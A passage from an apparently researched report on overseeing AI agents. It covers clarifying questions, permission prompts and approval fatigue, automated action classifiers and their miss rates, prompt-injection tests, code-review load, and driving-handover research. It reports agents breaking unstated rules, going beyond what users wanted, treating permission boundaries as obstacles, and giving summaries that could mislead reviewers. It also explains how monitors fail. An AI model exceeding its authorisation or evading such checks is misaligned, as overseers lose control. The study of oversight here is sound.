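| None | 77% | 99% | 77% | – |
| Goal | 14% | 93% | 13% | 37% |
| Context, such as which data to use | 21% | 92% | 19% | 29% |
| Rules | 78% | 5% | 0% | 3% |

Agents that weren't given a goal often got stuck and asked, but those that weren't told the rules had no reason to stop. They finished as often as usual and broke a rule nearly every time. The test was harsh because the researchers held agents to rules nobody had told them, but employers do the same when they assume a rule is obvious. The formula for deciding when to ask can't help here, since an agent that doesn't suspect a rule exists has no doubt to weigh. Huang and colleagues sensibly advise users to state permissions and limits before they refine anything else.

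The harness mattered more than the model in this study too. Agents asked in about 27% of the incompletely specified runs with one harness and in 9–11% with the other three. A team that changes its harness should therefore retest how often its agent asks, even if the model stays the same.

### Teaching models to ask

Ordinary training can discourage questions. When developers reward a model for its next reply alone, a complete answer tends to look more helpful than a question, even if it rests on a wrong assumption. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead reward a reply for what it leads to. After each candidate reply, a second model plays the user and continues the conversation for a couple of turns. The reward has three parts:

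- how well the resulting work matches a reference solution, such as a correct answer to a maths problem;
- a penalty for the amount of text the user has to read and write;
- a score from another model for how engaging the conversation was.

A question can score well under this scheme if the answer improves the final result.

The researchers used it to train Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, on simulated conversations about document editing, programming and mathematics. They report an average relative improvement of 18.5% in task performance over the best untrained alternative, the same model with instructions to ask questions. The absolute gains were small. The scores of the version that did best overall rose from 11% to 13% in programming and from 12.5% to 16.5% in mathematics. Its engagement score in document editing rose much more, from 62 to 92 out of 100, but the training had rewarded engagement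 directly.

A study with 201 people provides stronger evidence. Each wrote a document with one of three assistants: the trained model, the original model, or the original with instructions to ask. Those with the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied and finished 10.4% sooner than those with the original. They also finished 15.6% sooner than those whose assistant had instructions to ask, one of whom complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over". So an assistant can ask questions and still save time. These were chat assistants, though, and an agent that works alone for an hour may interrupt someone who is busy with another job.

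Wu and colleagues also tested whether the trained model could tell when it needed to ask for clarification, using a question-answering benchmark it hadn't seen in training. It asked on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training, and on 28% of clear questions, up from 10%. The gap between the two rates grew from about 7 points to 25, so the model became better at recognising ambiguity, but it also became more likely to ask in general.

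Trinh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a model for the questions it asks. They trained Qwen3 32B, a mid-sized open model, on 120 HiL-Bench tasks from each of two fields, programming and databases, with a separate run for each. A question about a real gap earned 0.3 points, and an irrelevant or repeated one lost 0.1. At the end of a task, the model also earned the share of gaps it had found. Both Ask-F1 and the share of completed tasks rose on 30 unseen tasks per field. Training on one field also improved the model's questions in the other, which suggests it learned something more general than where databases tend to have gaps.

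If only the points per question count, these rewards favor asking whenever the chance of finding a real gap is above 25%. In a task with four gaps, finding another one also adds 0.25 to the reward at the end, which lowers the break-even chance to about 15%. Such a low threshold may suit tasks that fail if any gap is missed. An agent for everyday office work would need a larger penalty for irrelevant questions, or one that depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do.

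Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, separate the decision to ask from the quality of the question. In their experiments, models that were only told to clarify either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to help. Their training data labels each request as ambiguous or clear, and the model receives a final bonus or penalty depending on whether it treated the request correctly. Each question also earns a reward based on how much the user's reply raises the probability that a frozen copy of the model assigns to the right answer. A vague question earns little because the reply barely changes that probability.

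Whether the user knows the answer also matters. *Asking What Matters* (2026) introduces CLARITI, a model trained to ask questions that are relevant to a programming task and that the user is likely to be able to answer. Its developers first examined 700 incomplete programming requests to find which kinds of information most affected success. The paper reports that agents solved 36.8% of tasks with CLARITI's questions and about as many with GPT-5's, but CLARITI asked an average of 3.0 questions per task, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5. If each question took three minutes to answer, CLARITI would save the user about six minutes per task. However, it asks all its questions before work begins, so it can't ask about anything that only becomes apparent later.

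### How asking goes wrong

The most common complaint is that agents ask for information they could have found themselves. Some participants in the CollabLLM study had to repeat information they had already given, even to the trained model. On HiL-Bench's programming tasks, only 26% of Claude Opus 4.6's questions addressed a registered gap, though a few of the others may have been reasonable questions that the benchmark's designers hadn't anticipated. At that rate, if each question takes three minutes, getting one useful answer takes more than eleven. That is worthwhile if the answer prevents an hour of wasted work, but not if it prevents only ten minutes. *LHAW* (2026), the collection from which Gulati and colleagues took their tasks, accounts for this waste by measuring the improvement in performance per question asked.

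*Leading questions* are harder to detect. In Feng and colleagues' example, a level-four agent asks its user to confirm a report format. The user can answer quickly, but a busy user may accept a format they would never have chosen. Some methods for level three also encourage leading questions. Dong and colleagues limit their agent to yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions to keep the calculation manageable, so the user can't pick an option the agent hasn't generated. Wu and colleagues' example of a good question is "Should I maintain an engaging tone in the conclusion like the introduction?", which suggests its answer.

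None of the rewards described above penalises leading questions. Simulated users make the problem harder to see, because they start with a fixed goal and will reject an option that doesn't match it. Real people often work out what they want during the task, as the designers who used CLEO did, and are easier to steer. An agent can reduce the risk by asking about the user's purpose before it offers options, and by letting the user give an answer that isn't listed.

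Simulated users are also too helpful. The one in HiL-Bench immediately gives the exact answer to any relevant question. It never misunderstands, says it doesn't know or gets tired of being asked. In the formula, this amounts to assuming that no answers are wrong. If 20% were wrong, the expected time lost by asking would be 3 + 0.2 × 60 = 15 minutes, and the threshold would fall from 95% to 75%. An agent that learned from a perfect user would therefore ask about many things it should have decided itself. Training with simulated users that sometimes give wrong, late or partial answers might help, but developers would still need to find out how often real users do so. Huang and colleagues avoid simulated users, but their estimates rest on the same generous assumption, that a single question brings back everything that was missing.

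Benchmarks that score only unaided completion reward agents for guessing when they should ask. If nobody is available to answer, an agent that stops to ask fails the task, while one that guesses sometimes passes. The best strategy is therefore to guess even at 10% confidence, and the score doesn't distinguish a lucky guess from knowledge. A developer who chooses between models on these scores may pick the one least willing to ask. A more useful test for level three would make someone available to answer, score the finished work, and deduct points for each question and each wrong guess.

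## Approving actions and reviewing results

In a permission prompt, the agent proposes one action, such as running a command, and waits for the user to allow or deny it. A consultation requires more thought from the user because the agent asks for something it doesn't know. Agents at any level can use permission prompts, but the prompts are closest to level four, where approval is the user's main job. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor began handing most of these decisions to automated checks, largely because users approved so many prompts without reading them closely.

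### Why prompts multiply

Claude Code's manual mode asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation. Codex asks less often because it works in a sandbox. By default it has no network access and can usually change only the current workspace, and it asks when it needs to go further, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample from OpenAI's own use in which 720 of 10,000 actions had to leave the sandbox. With manual approval, the user would still have faced a prompt about every 14 actions, often for something as ordinary as fetching a web page.

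Many approval prompts are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 31 of them, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but a user who approves it authorises whatever the script contains. Even when the user understands the command, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge it may lie elsewhere. For example, an agent might read a customer list and later email a spreadsheet to a supplier. Each step looks harmless on its own, but the spreadsheet may contain the list.

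Many users respond by switching the prompts off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, about half the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Many of these rules covered every Python script, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with no prompts at all. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had also allowed every command beginning with "python". Without an automated check, these users' commands would often run with no check at all.

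### One dangerous command per tester

The 13.6% catch rate in the earlier cost example comes from a trial that Anthropic ran before it changed Claude Code's default. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. Anthropic also put the same commands through its classifier, a separate model that allows or blocks each action.

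Anthropic published most of the figures in this table, and the others follow from them.

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Classifier blocked it** | 137 | 800 | 937 (89%) |
| **Classifier allowed it** | 6 | 110 | 116 (11%) |
| **Total** | 143 (13.6%) | 910 (86.4%) | 1,053 |

Requiring commands to pass both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 of them, only six more than the classifier stopped alone.

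The testers also got worse with time. They stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is *approval fatigue*, the decline in attention when a person has to approve many actions in a row. Fatigue may not account for the whole drop, because the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. It also doesn't explain why testers who had just started approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so shorter sessions would not have made them good supervisors. They may have brought a habit of approving from other work, or not understood the commands. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval can reflect habit or pressure to keep moving as well as fatigue, so a product shouldn't treat it as a sign of trust.

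The trial has serious limits. Anthropic was testing its own product and announced the results along with a decision to make that product the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted a database. Developers protecting their own work would probably check commands more carefully. The commands were also "clearly dangerous", the kind the classifier is built to block, and the trial didn't measure how many harmless commands each side would have stopped. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is so wide that these problems probably don't change which side did better, at least for obvious dangers, but the 13.6% figure may not apply to other supervisors.

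An independent experiment in Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found a much higher figure. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action stopped about 60% of the seven. The prompts described each action in plain language, including any amount or recipient. More than a third of the actions went beyond the task, which gave people a reason to stay alert, and 18 prompts leave little time for fatigue. Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. Most people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, perhaps because they were glad to have it done.

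Yan also tested two ways to reduce the number of prompts. In one group, a model let eight routine actions through and asked the person about the other ten, including all seven out-of-bounds actions. This group stopped 54% of the out-of-bounds actions, so fewer prompts didn't make people noticeably more careful. People in another group set their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the out-of-bounds actions that the assistant asked about. Overall, they stopped only about 40% of out-of-bounds actions.

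Fewer prompts could still help over a longer day. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request, and finds that asking about more actions can make a system less safe. The paper doesn't test this on people, but Anthropic's figures show how it could happen. If a tired reviewer catches 5% of dangerous actions and a fresh one catches 17%, a filter that passes only 30% of dangerous actions to a fresh reviewer stops about 5% of them, as many as asking a tired reviewer about every action. It is better for the software to block a suspicious action by default than to ask a person about it.

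### Why people reject plans more often

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent submitted for approval. This suggests that people pay more attention to plans than to permission prompts, but it doesn't show that they catch more errors in plans.

An approval rate can't measure attention by itself. If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect supervisor will approve 99.9% of them, and so might someone who never reads the prompts. The planted command is much better evidence because the right answer was known. Plans have no such answer. A user may reject a sound plan because they would prefer a different programming library, or because reading it reminded them of something they forgot to mention. A plan also contains more decisions than a single command, so users have more to object to.

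Rejecting a plan is useful even when the reason is personal preference, because changes take the least work before the agent starts. It also shows that the user has read enough of the plan to form an opinion.

### How the classifier decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the company replaced most approval prompts. Actions that can't change anything, such as searching files, run without a check. Edits inside the project folder also run without a check, because version control keeps a record that the user can review later. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier.

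The classifier works in two stages. It first quickly decides whether to allow or block the action, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it decides to block, it reviews the same information again and reasons before deciding. Anthropic reports how each stage performed on ordinary actions from its employees' sessions and on real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted.

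| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 ordinary actions) | Dangerous actions allowed (52 real cases) |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets through more of the dangerous actions. The 17% rate is based on about nine of 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. The agent therefore can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and instructions hidden in a web page can't reach it directly. The classifier compares each action with more than twenty rules against actions such as destroying data, sending secrets elsewhere or changing shared systems. Then it considers exceptions and whether the user authorised the action. A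 request to "clean up my branches", for instance, doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them. In most of the cases Anthropic examined where the classifier allowed a dangerous action, it had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

When the classifier blocks an action, it doesn't usually interrupt the user. The agent receives the reason and either looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If no user is available, it ends the process. The classifier should never approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside the organisation, so a user who wants to take one must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

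Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans on 14 August 2026, but large organisations still had to opt in. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps the following week.

The company also looked for harm in real use by having a model grade sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and the comparison leaves out unflagged sessions, so the difference may partly reflect who uses each mode and for what.

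*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study by outside researchers, tested deliberately ambiguous cases and found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported.

Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, meaning the live systems that customers depend on. People caught little in the trial, but someone who turns on manual approval for a few commands on a live database knows exactly why they are looking, unlike the testers. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who verifies each action by hand when a session touches live systems. Anthropic gives no figure for how much better such a person does. In Claude Code, manual approval also replaces the classifier, so the user gains one check but loses another. It would be better to require both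 for the riskiest actions.

### Automated review at OpenAI and Cursor

OpenAI and Cursor both call their version Auto-review. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) describes Cursor's version, which is now the default for new users. In all three products, a separate model judges the risky minority of actions and, when it blocks one, tells the agent why.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
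|---|---|---|---|
| Actions it reviews | Most commands, web requests and edits outside the project | Actions that need to leave the sandbox | Actions that existing rules and the sandbox don't settle |
| What it can read | User's messages and agent's actions | Also parts of the results of earlier actions | Also files in the project |
| What it blocks | 0.4% of harmless actions | About 1% of reviewed actions | About 4% of reviewed actions |
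| Reported catch rate | 83% of 52 real cases; 89% of planted commands | 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach | None given |
| When a person has to step in | After repeated blocks, or if the agent asks | For 3 of 10,000 actions in the illustrative sample | In about 7% of chats |

The catch rates aren't comparable, because each company chose its own cases and the artificial cases may be easier to recognise. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stops for approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. They also say a separate model should judge actions because the main agent, whose job is to finish the task, may treat a permission boundary as another obstacle.

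The main design choice is how much the checker can read. Cursor's classifier can open a script before deciding whether it is safe to run, whereas a checker that receives only the command cannot inspect the script's contents unless the agent wrote it during the same session. But an attacker could hide instructions in any extra file the checker reads. Anthropic found that its classifier did worse on cases of overreach when it could also read the agent's messages and the results of the agent's actions.

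Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic commissioned, compared two of the products on 72 attacks that used hidden instructions, with ten attempts at each. No attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's Auto-review. Nearly all of Claude's advantage comes from the models rather than the check, because the average success rate against Anthropic's models was only 0.09% without one. The check made a much bigger difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, against which 19.03% of attempts succeeded without it.

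### Reviewing finished work

When software handles the individual actions, people see more of the work only after it is finished. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, told Vorwerck that he started an agent at ten in the evening and found three *pull requests* in the morning. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that colleagues can review before adding it to the main code. Reviewing in batches lets a person judge each change as a whole, when it suits them, instead of judging hundreds of commands as they happen.

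Batching works only if nothing takes effect before the review. A code change can wait, but reviewing an email after the agent has sent it is too late to prevent harm. The Nuro engineer therefore goes back to checking each comment individually when the agent comments on colleagues' code in his name. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. Vorwerck interviewed satisfied customers for Anthropic's website, so these cases show how some teams work but not how effective their practices are.

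Agents can produce more than people can read, even in batches. The best evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI tools, with no limit on their use, to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

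| | Before the goal | April 2026 or end of study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Typical (median) size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

The total number of pull requests roughly tripled, but the company had only about one and a half times as many reviewers, so each had about twice as many to handle. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without a comment. If reviewers had examined the extra changes as closely as before, they would probably have written more comments, although some may have read the code and found nothing wrong.

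The share of changes the company had to undo didn't rise as human review declined. This supports the argument in *The End of Code Review* that much routine review isn't worth the time, but only weakly, because a change can contain a security hole or be hard to maintain for years before anyone undoes it. He and colleagues treat the result only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They also studied a single company with generous AI budgets and many new projects, where reducing human review was unusually likely to go well.

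Human review has also declined outside that company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 AI-related open-source projects and found that reviewers were writing fewer comments per thousand lines of code. The rate fell even for changes with no visible sign of AI, so people may be reading all code less closely, including their colleagues'.

Reviewers can use AI to help them keep up with the volume of work. Among the developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% had used it to understand a pull request or guide their review. Only 25% had used it to decide which changes within a pull request to focus on, and 13% to choose between pull requests. The survey found no sign that AI review solves the volume problem. It also adds some work, since 89% checked whether an AI tool's comments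 on a pull request were valid.

Code can still have faults when an automated reviewer reports none. OpenAI runs its own reviewer on every internal pull request and deliberately lets it miss some faults to reduce false alarms, because people stop using a tool that raises too many.

An agent's summary of its work saves time but can mislead the reviewer. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its classifier so that they can't influence its decisions, but a person who starts with the agent's summary has no such protection. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* mentions work in which Google DeepMind researchers anticipate attacks designed to tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries. A safer summary would come from a separate model that reads the changes and links each statement to the relevant lines.

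Tests are more dependable than human review because fatigue doesn't affect them. However, if the agent writes both the code and its tests, it can build the same misunderstanding into both. A reviewer with ten minutes may learn more by checking whether the tests match what the user wanted than by skimming several hundred lines of code.

### What the evidence counts against

The evidence is strongest against asking a person to approve actions one at a time. This weakens the case for level four most, along with the case for any level-two or level-three agent that relies on the same prompts for safety. The evidence applies much less to sharing a plan or consulting the user, because the person then supplies information that the agent lacks.

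When people give an agent a task, they often leave out limits that seem obvious to them, such as whose old files it may delete. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) added a sentence stating these limits to each request. The automated checks in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code then missed far fewer forbidden actions. They also blocked fewer legitimate ones, though for Codex that improvement could have been chance.

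The agents themselves improved even more. Each product attempted the same 128 tasks with and without the extra sentence.

| | Tasks with forbidden changes, original request | With limits stated | Tasks that ended correctly, original request | With limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 | 0 | 25% | 94% |
| Codex | 54 | 0 | 34% | 99% |
| Qwen Code | 24 | 0 | 21% | 49% |

One sentence stating the limits at the start prevented mistakes that a user might have missed among dozens of prompts. However, the researchers took the limits from the benchmark's answers, so every sentence was complete and correct. Real users will forget some limits. A level-two agent can remind them by showing a plan that names what it intends to change, and a level-three agent can ask. Yang and colleagues recommend asking when the limits are unclear, but they didn't measure how many questions this would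 take.

A product can also let users do more than approve or reject an action without sharing the whole plan with them. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, Amazon's Bedrock Agents can return an action to a person, who can change its details or add context before it runs. However, a leading question can turn a consultation into a permission prompt, which a busy user may answer as automatically as the testers did.

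Plan review may fail in the same way. Most people in the *Plan-Then-Execute* experiment trusted even the flawed plans, and that experiment is closer to a test of whether people catch errors than the 39% rejection rate is. A developer who replaces prompts with plan review could repeat Anthropic's trial with an error planted in the plan, to see whether users notice it before relying on them to catch real ones.

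## Taking over in time: the evidence from driving

Most of the testers in Anthropic's trial approved a dangerous command that appeared among harmless ones. Drivers of partly automated cars have a similar job, with long uneventful stretches, but they may have only seconds to react when something goes wrong. Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, abandoned this arrangement and developed cars that need no driver. In 2026 Mercedes-Benz and BMW dropped driving level three from their revised models. These decisions are the strongest precedent for skipping the middle levels of autonomy, although the two carmakers went back to driving level two, where the driver has to watch the road.

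### What the driver has to do

Some cars enforce the constant supervision that level-two driving requires. BMW's iX3 won't move if its camera detects that the driver isn't paying attention, according to BMWBLOG.

A driver using Mercedes's level-three system, Drive Pilot, has 10 seconds to take over after a takeover request, carsales reports. The main international rule for level-three cars, UN Regulation 157, requires the car to handle every situation while it is driving, including its own failures. The text, which MarkLines reproduces, also requires the car to be able to stop by itself if the driver doesn't respond properly. The car must stop showing films and games on its screens as soon as it issues a takeover request.

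Level-two driving automation requires drivers to pay constant attention while they have almost nothing to do, whereas level three requires them to take over quickly after being busy with something else.

### Why Google gave up on handovers

In 2013 Google gave cars with a motorway-driving system to a handful of employees with long commutes, who agreed to keep their eyes on the road at all times and knew that cameras were recording them (Jalopnik, *Google's Waymo Asked People To Test Its Semi-Autonomous Car Tech*). The footage showed people napping, putting on makeup and using their phones at up to 56 miles per hour (90 km/h) (Dave, 2017, *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel*). A couple of days after one employee fell asleep, Google decided to work only on cars that need no human intervention. When Waymo first showed the videos, its chief executive,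 John Krafcik, said, "It's hard to take over because they have lost contextual awareness" (CleanTechnica, 2017).

The employees in this test had agreed to the terms of driving level two, though people often cite the test as evidence against level three. It shows most directly that some people won't watch the road for long when the car drives well, even if they have promised to and know that a camera is recording them. Krafcik's remark about awareness also applies to a level-three driver, who is allowed to look away.

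The test involved few people, and the company released the videos four years later, when it was developing the alternative. The reports don't give the share of testers who stopped watching or measure how well anyone took over. The best evidence on that comes from experiments.

### How long a takeover takes

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies, nearly all of which used driving simulators. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 papers, reports that these averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72. The longest came from an experiment in which the car counted down for 60 seconds, so those drivers did not need to respond quickly.

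Drivers generally take longer to take over when they have more time. Zhang and colleagues cite Eriksson and Stanton's review of 25 earlier studies, which found this pattern for the most common time budgets. A time budget is the time between the car's request for the driver to take over and the moment the car reaches its limit.

| Time budget | Average takeover time |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 1.14 seconds |
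| 4 seconds | 2.05 seconds |
| 6 seconds | 2.69 seconds |
| 7 seconds | 3.04 seconds |

Zhang and colleagues also found that people took over sooner when they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment, and when the request came as a sound or vibration. Holding a device or doing a visual task slowed them down. Age made no consistent difference.

Average takeover times don't show how long the slowest drivers take, and those drivers matter most for safety. In a 2018 experiment that Liang and colleagues include, young drivers who had been reading took an average of 3.61 seconds to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.79. If their times followed a lognormal distribution, which has the long tail of slow responses that such studies usually find, about 5% of them would need more than 7 seconds and just under 1% would need more than 10. Earlier reviewers had judged anything below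 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver and 10 seconds adequate. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in 10 seconds.

Giving every driver far more time isn't a complete solution, because drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues conclude that results get worse again when the time allowed is unnecessarily long. They suggest that the car predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer, but they don't have a figure for the best buffer.

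A quick takeover can also be a bad one. Liang and colleagues measure takeover time up to the driver's first deliberate input, usually when the steering wheel has turned by two degrees or the brake pedal has moved a tenth of the way. A driver can do either without understanding the traffic. Short time budgets tend to produce fast takeovers and overreactions, while longer ones lead to steadier driving and fewer accidents, up to a point. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020), written by two members of the team that did the 129-study analysis, notes that the analysis measured the time drivers took, not the quality of their takeovers, and that collisions come from the outliers.

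### Whether shared driving prevents crashes

Level-two driving systems have been in use long enough to produce crash data, and the results are disappointing. IIHS (2024), a research institute funded by US insurers, found little evidence in crash and insurance data that partial automation prevents collisions. The clearest data came from BMW and Nissan cars that had been in use for years, so newer systems may do better. IIHS's president, David Harkey, called partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats". The finding counts against the idea that a person and a machine must be safer together because each can catch the other's mistakes, though it doesn't show that these systems cause crashes.

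Waymo's figures for cars without a driver are much better. Its September 2026 update compares 270 million driverless miles in five US metropolitan areas, through the end of June, with benchmarks for human drivers. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes causing injury and 95% fewer causing serious injury or worse. It puts the reduction at 841 injury crashes, which implies its cars had about 185 where human drivers would have had about 1,025.

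Waymo did this analysis itself. Quartz (2026) reports that the underlying research has been peer-reviewed, but also that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The human benchmarks are for ordinary streets, whereas Mercedes and BMW designed their level-three systems for motorways, so the two records cover mostly different kinds of road.

Waymo also compares its cars with people driving by themselves. Thirteen years after Google changed course, the comparison is good evidence that full autonomy can be much safer than human driving in chosen places. It can't show whether a supervising driver would make the same car safer or less safe.

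### Driving level three in late 2026

Carmakers abandoned level-three driving because they had trouble selling it, not because it had a bad safety record. The systems worked in very few conditions, according to BMWBLOG, S&P Global (2026) and an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026).

| | Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot | BMW Personal Pilot L3 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | German approval in late 2021 | Option on the 7 Series from March 2024 |
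| Top speed | 64 km/h, later 95 km/h in Germany | 60 km/h |
| Conditions | Mapped motorways, in daylight and good weather | No rain, roadworks, toll plazas or temperatures below 3°C |
| Price in Germany | €5,000–9,000 | €5,000–6,000 |

Joachim Post, BMW's head of research and development, said demand for level three was too low to make a profit. BMW's level-two replacement costs €1,450 on the iX3. *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) reported in November that BMW was still developing level three.

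Mercedes's plans are less clear. In June, Georges Massing of Mercedes told Dickmann (2026) that the company was "not giving up on Level 3" and was working on a version for speeds up to 130 km/h. By November, according to 凤凰网, Mercedes's technology chief was planning to skip level three and go straight to level four, with production after 2030.

The law was part of the problem, because although Regulation 157 has allowed speeds of up to 130 km/h since January 2023, each country has to put the change into national law. S&P Global names Croatia, the Czech Republic and Germany among the few that have done so. A broader UN regulation on automated driving is due for adoption at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object, according to a United Nations notice (2026). It would require automated cars to drive at least as well as a competent human, UN News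 (2026) reports.

S&P Global also stresses that the manufacturer is liable while a level-three system is driving, whereas the driver remains responsible at level two. A company can therefore sell many of the same features at lower legal risk by requiring the customer to keep watching the road. Makers of AI agents have a similar incentive to describe a product as supervised, whether or not anyone can supervise it well.

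The commercial explanation may be incomplete. TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026) also says that narrow conditions and the price limited sales, but adds that the handover problem was "managed rather than solved". Limiting the system to low speeds and fair weather kept takeovers manageable but made the product less useful.

### When an agent can wait

Much of this evidence doesn't apply to software agents. A car on a motorway can't wait for an answer, and even stopping there can be dangerous. Most software agents can stop between actions, save their work and continue the next day, and people can undo many of the agents' mistakes. A level-three agent that needs to know which data source its user trusts has no reason to make the user answer within 10 seconds.

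Waiting for an answer still delays the work. In the earlier example, a wrong guess wasted 60 minutes and a question took 3, so the agent should ask whenever its confidence was below 95%. Suppose it asks at midnight, the person answers at eight in the morning, and each idle minute counts as six seconds of a person's time. The wait adds the equivalent of 48 minutes, so the agent should ask only if its confidence is below 15%. If the answer comes within ten minutes, the threshold is still about 93%.

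In some jobs, the situation also changes while the agent waits. The table gives examples and, for each one, something the agent might do if nobody answers in time.

| Work | What happens during a pause | Possible fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Trading | Prices move, so the agent's positions may lose money | Cancel orders that have not gone through |
| Live customer contact | The customer waits or hangs up | Offer a call from a member of staff |
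| Security response | The attacker continues | Disconnect the affected computer |
| Physical machines | A vehicle keeps moving, or a robot arm is left holding a load | Move to a safe resting position |
| Work with high idle costs | Rented hardware or a waiting crew costs money | Do other work that doesn't depend on the answer |

Someone has to choose these fallbacks before the agent starts, as carmakers do when they program a car to stop if its driver doesn't respond. Fallbacks can also do harm. Cancelling orders leaves existing positions open, and disconnecting a shop's payment server may lose more money than the attack would have. If no fallback is acceptable, the remaining options are the two Ghanem gives, preset limits or no automation.

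Even in an office job, saved work can become outdated. A colleague may edit the same file overnight, or a supplier may withdraw a quote. The agent then has to check what has changed before it continues, or it will act on a person's answer to an outdated question.

The argument from pausing also holds only if the agent pauses when it should. An agent that is confidently wrong will send a payment or an email without asking. Its supervisor, like a driver at level two, then has to notice the danger without any warning, and the action may take less than a second. For such actions, blocking the agent until someone approves is safer than relying on a person to intervene, although an approver who isn't paying attention can still let a mistake through.

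### Understanding hours of work

Pausing gives a person time to react, but they still have to understand what they are taking over. Google's testers had lost track of the traffic around them. Someone who returns to an agent after six hours may need to work out what it has tried, what it assumed and whether its earlier results are sound. Two people who tested Magentic-UI had trouble with this after much shorter absences.

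Driving research suggests that people may take over more slowly in complex situations. In a 2016 experiment by Körber's team, which Liang and colleagues include, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. A phone conversation added less than 0.4 seconds at any traffic level. This is weak evidence about agents, because a driver can see the whole situation through the windscreen, while a supervisor has to open files and logs to see much of an agent's work.

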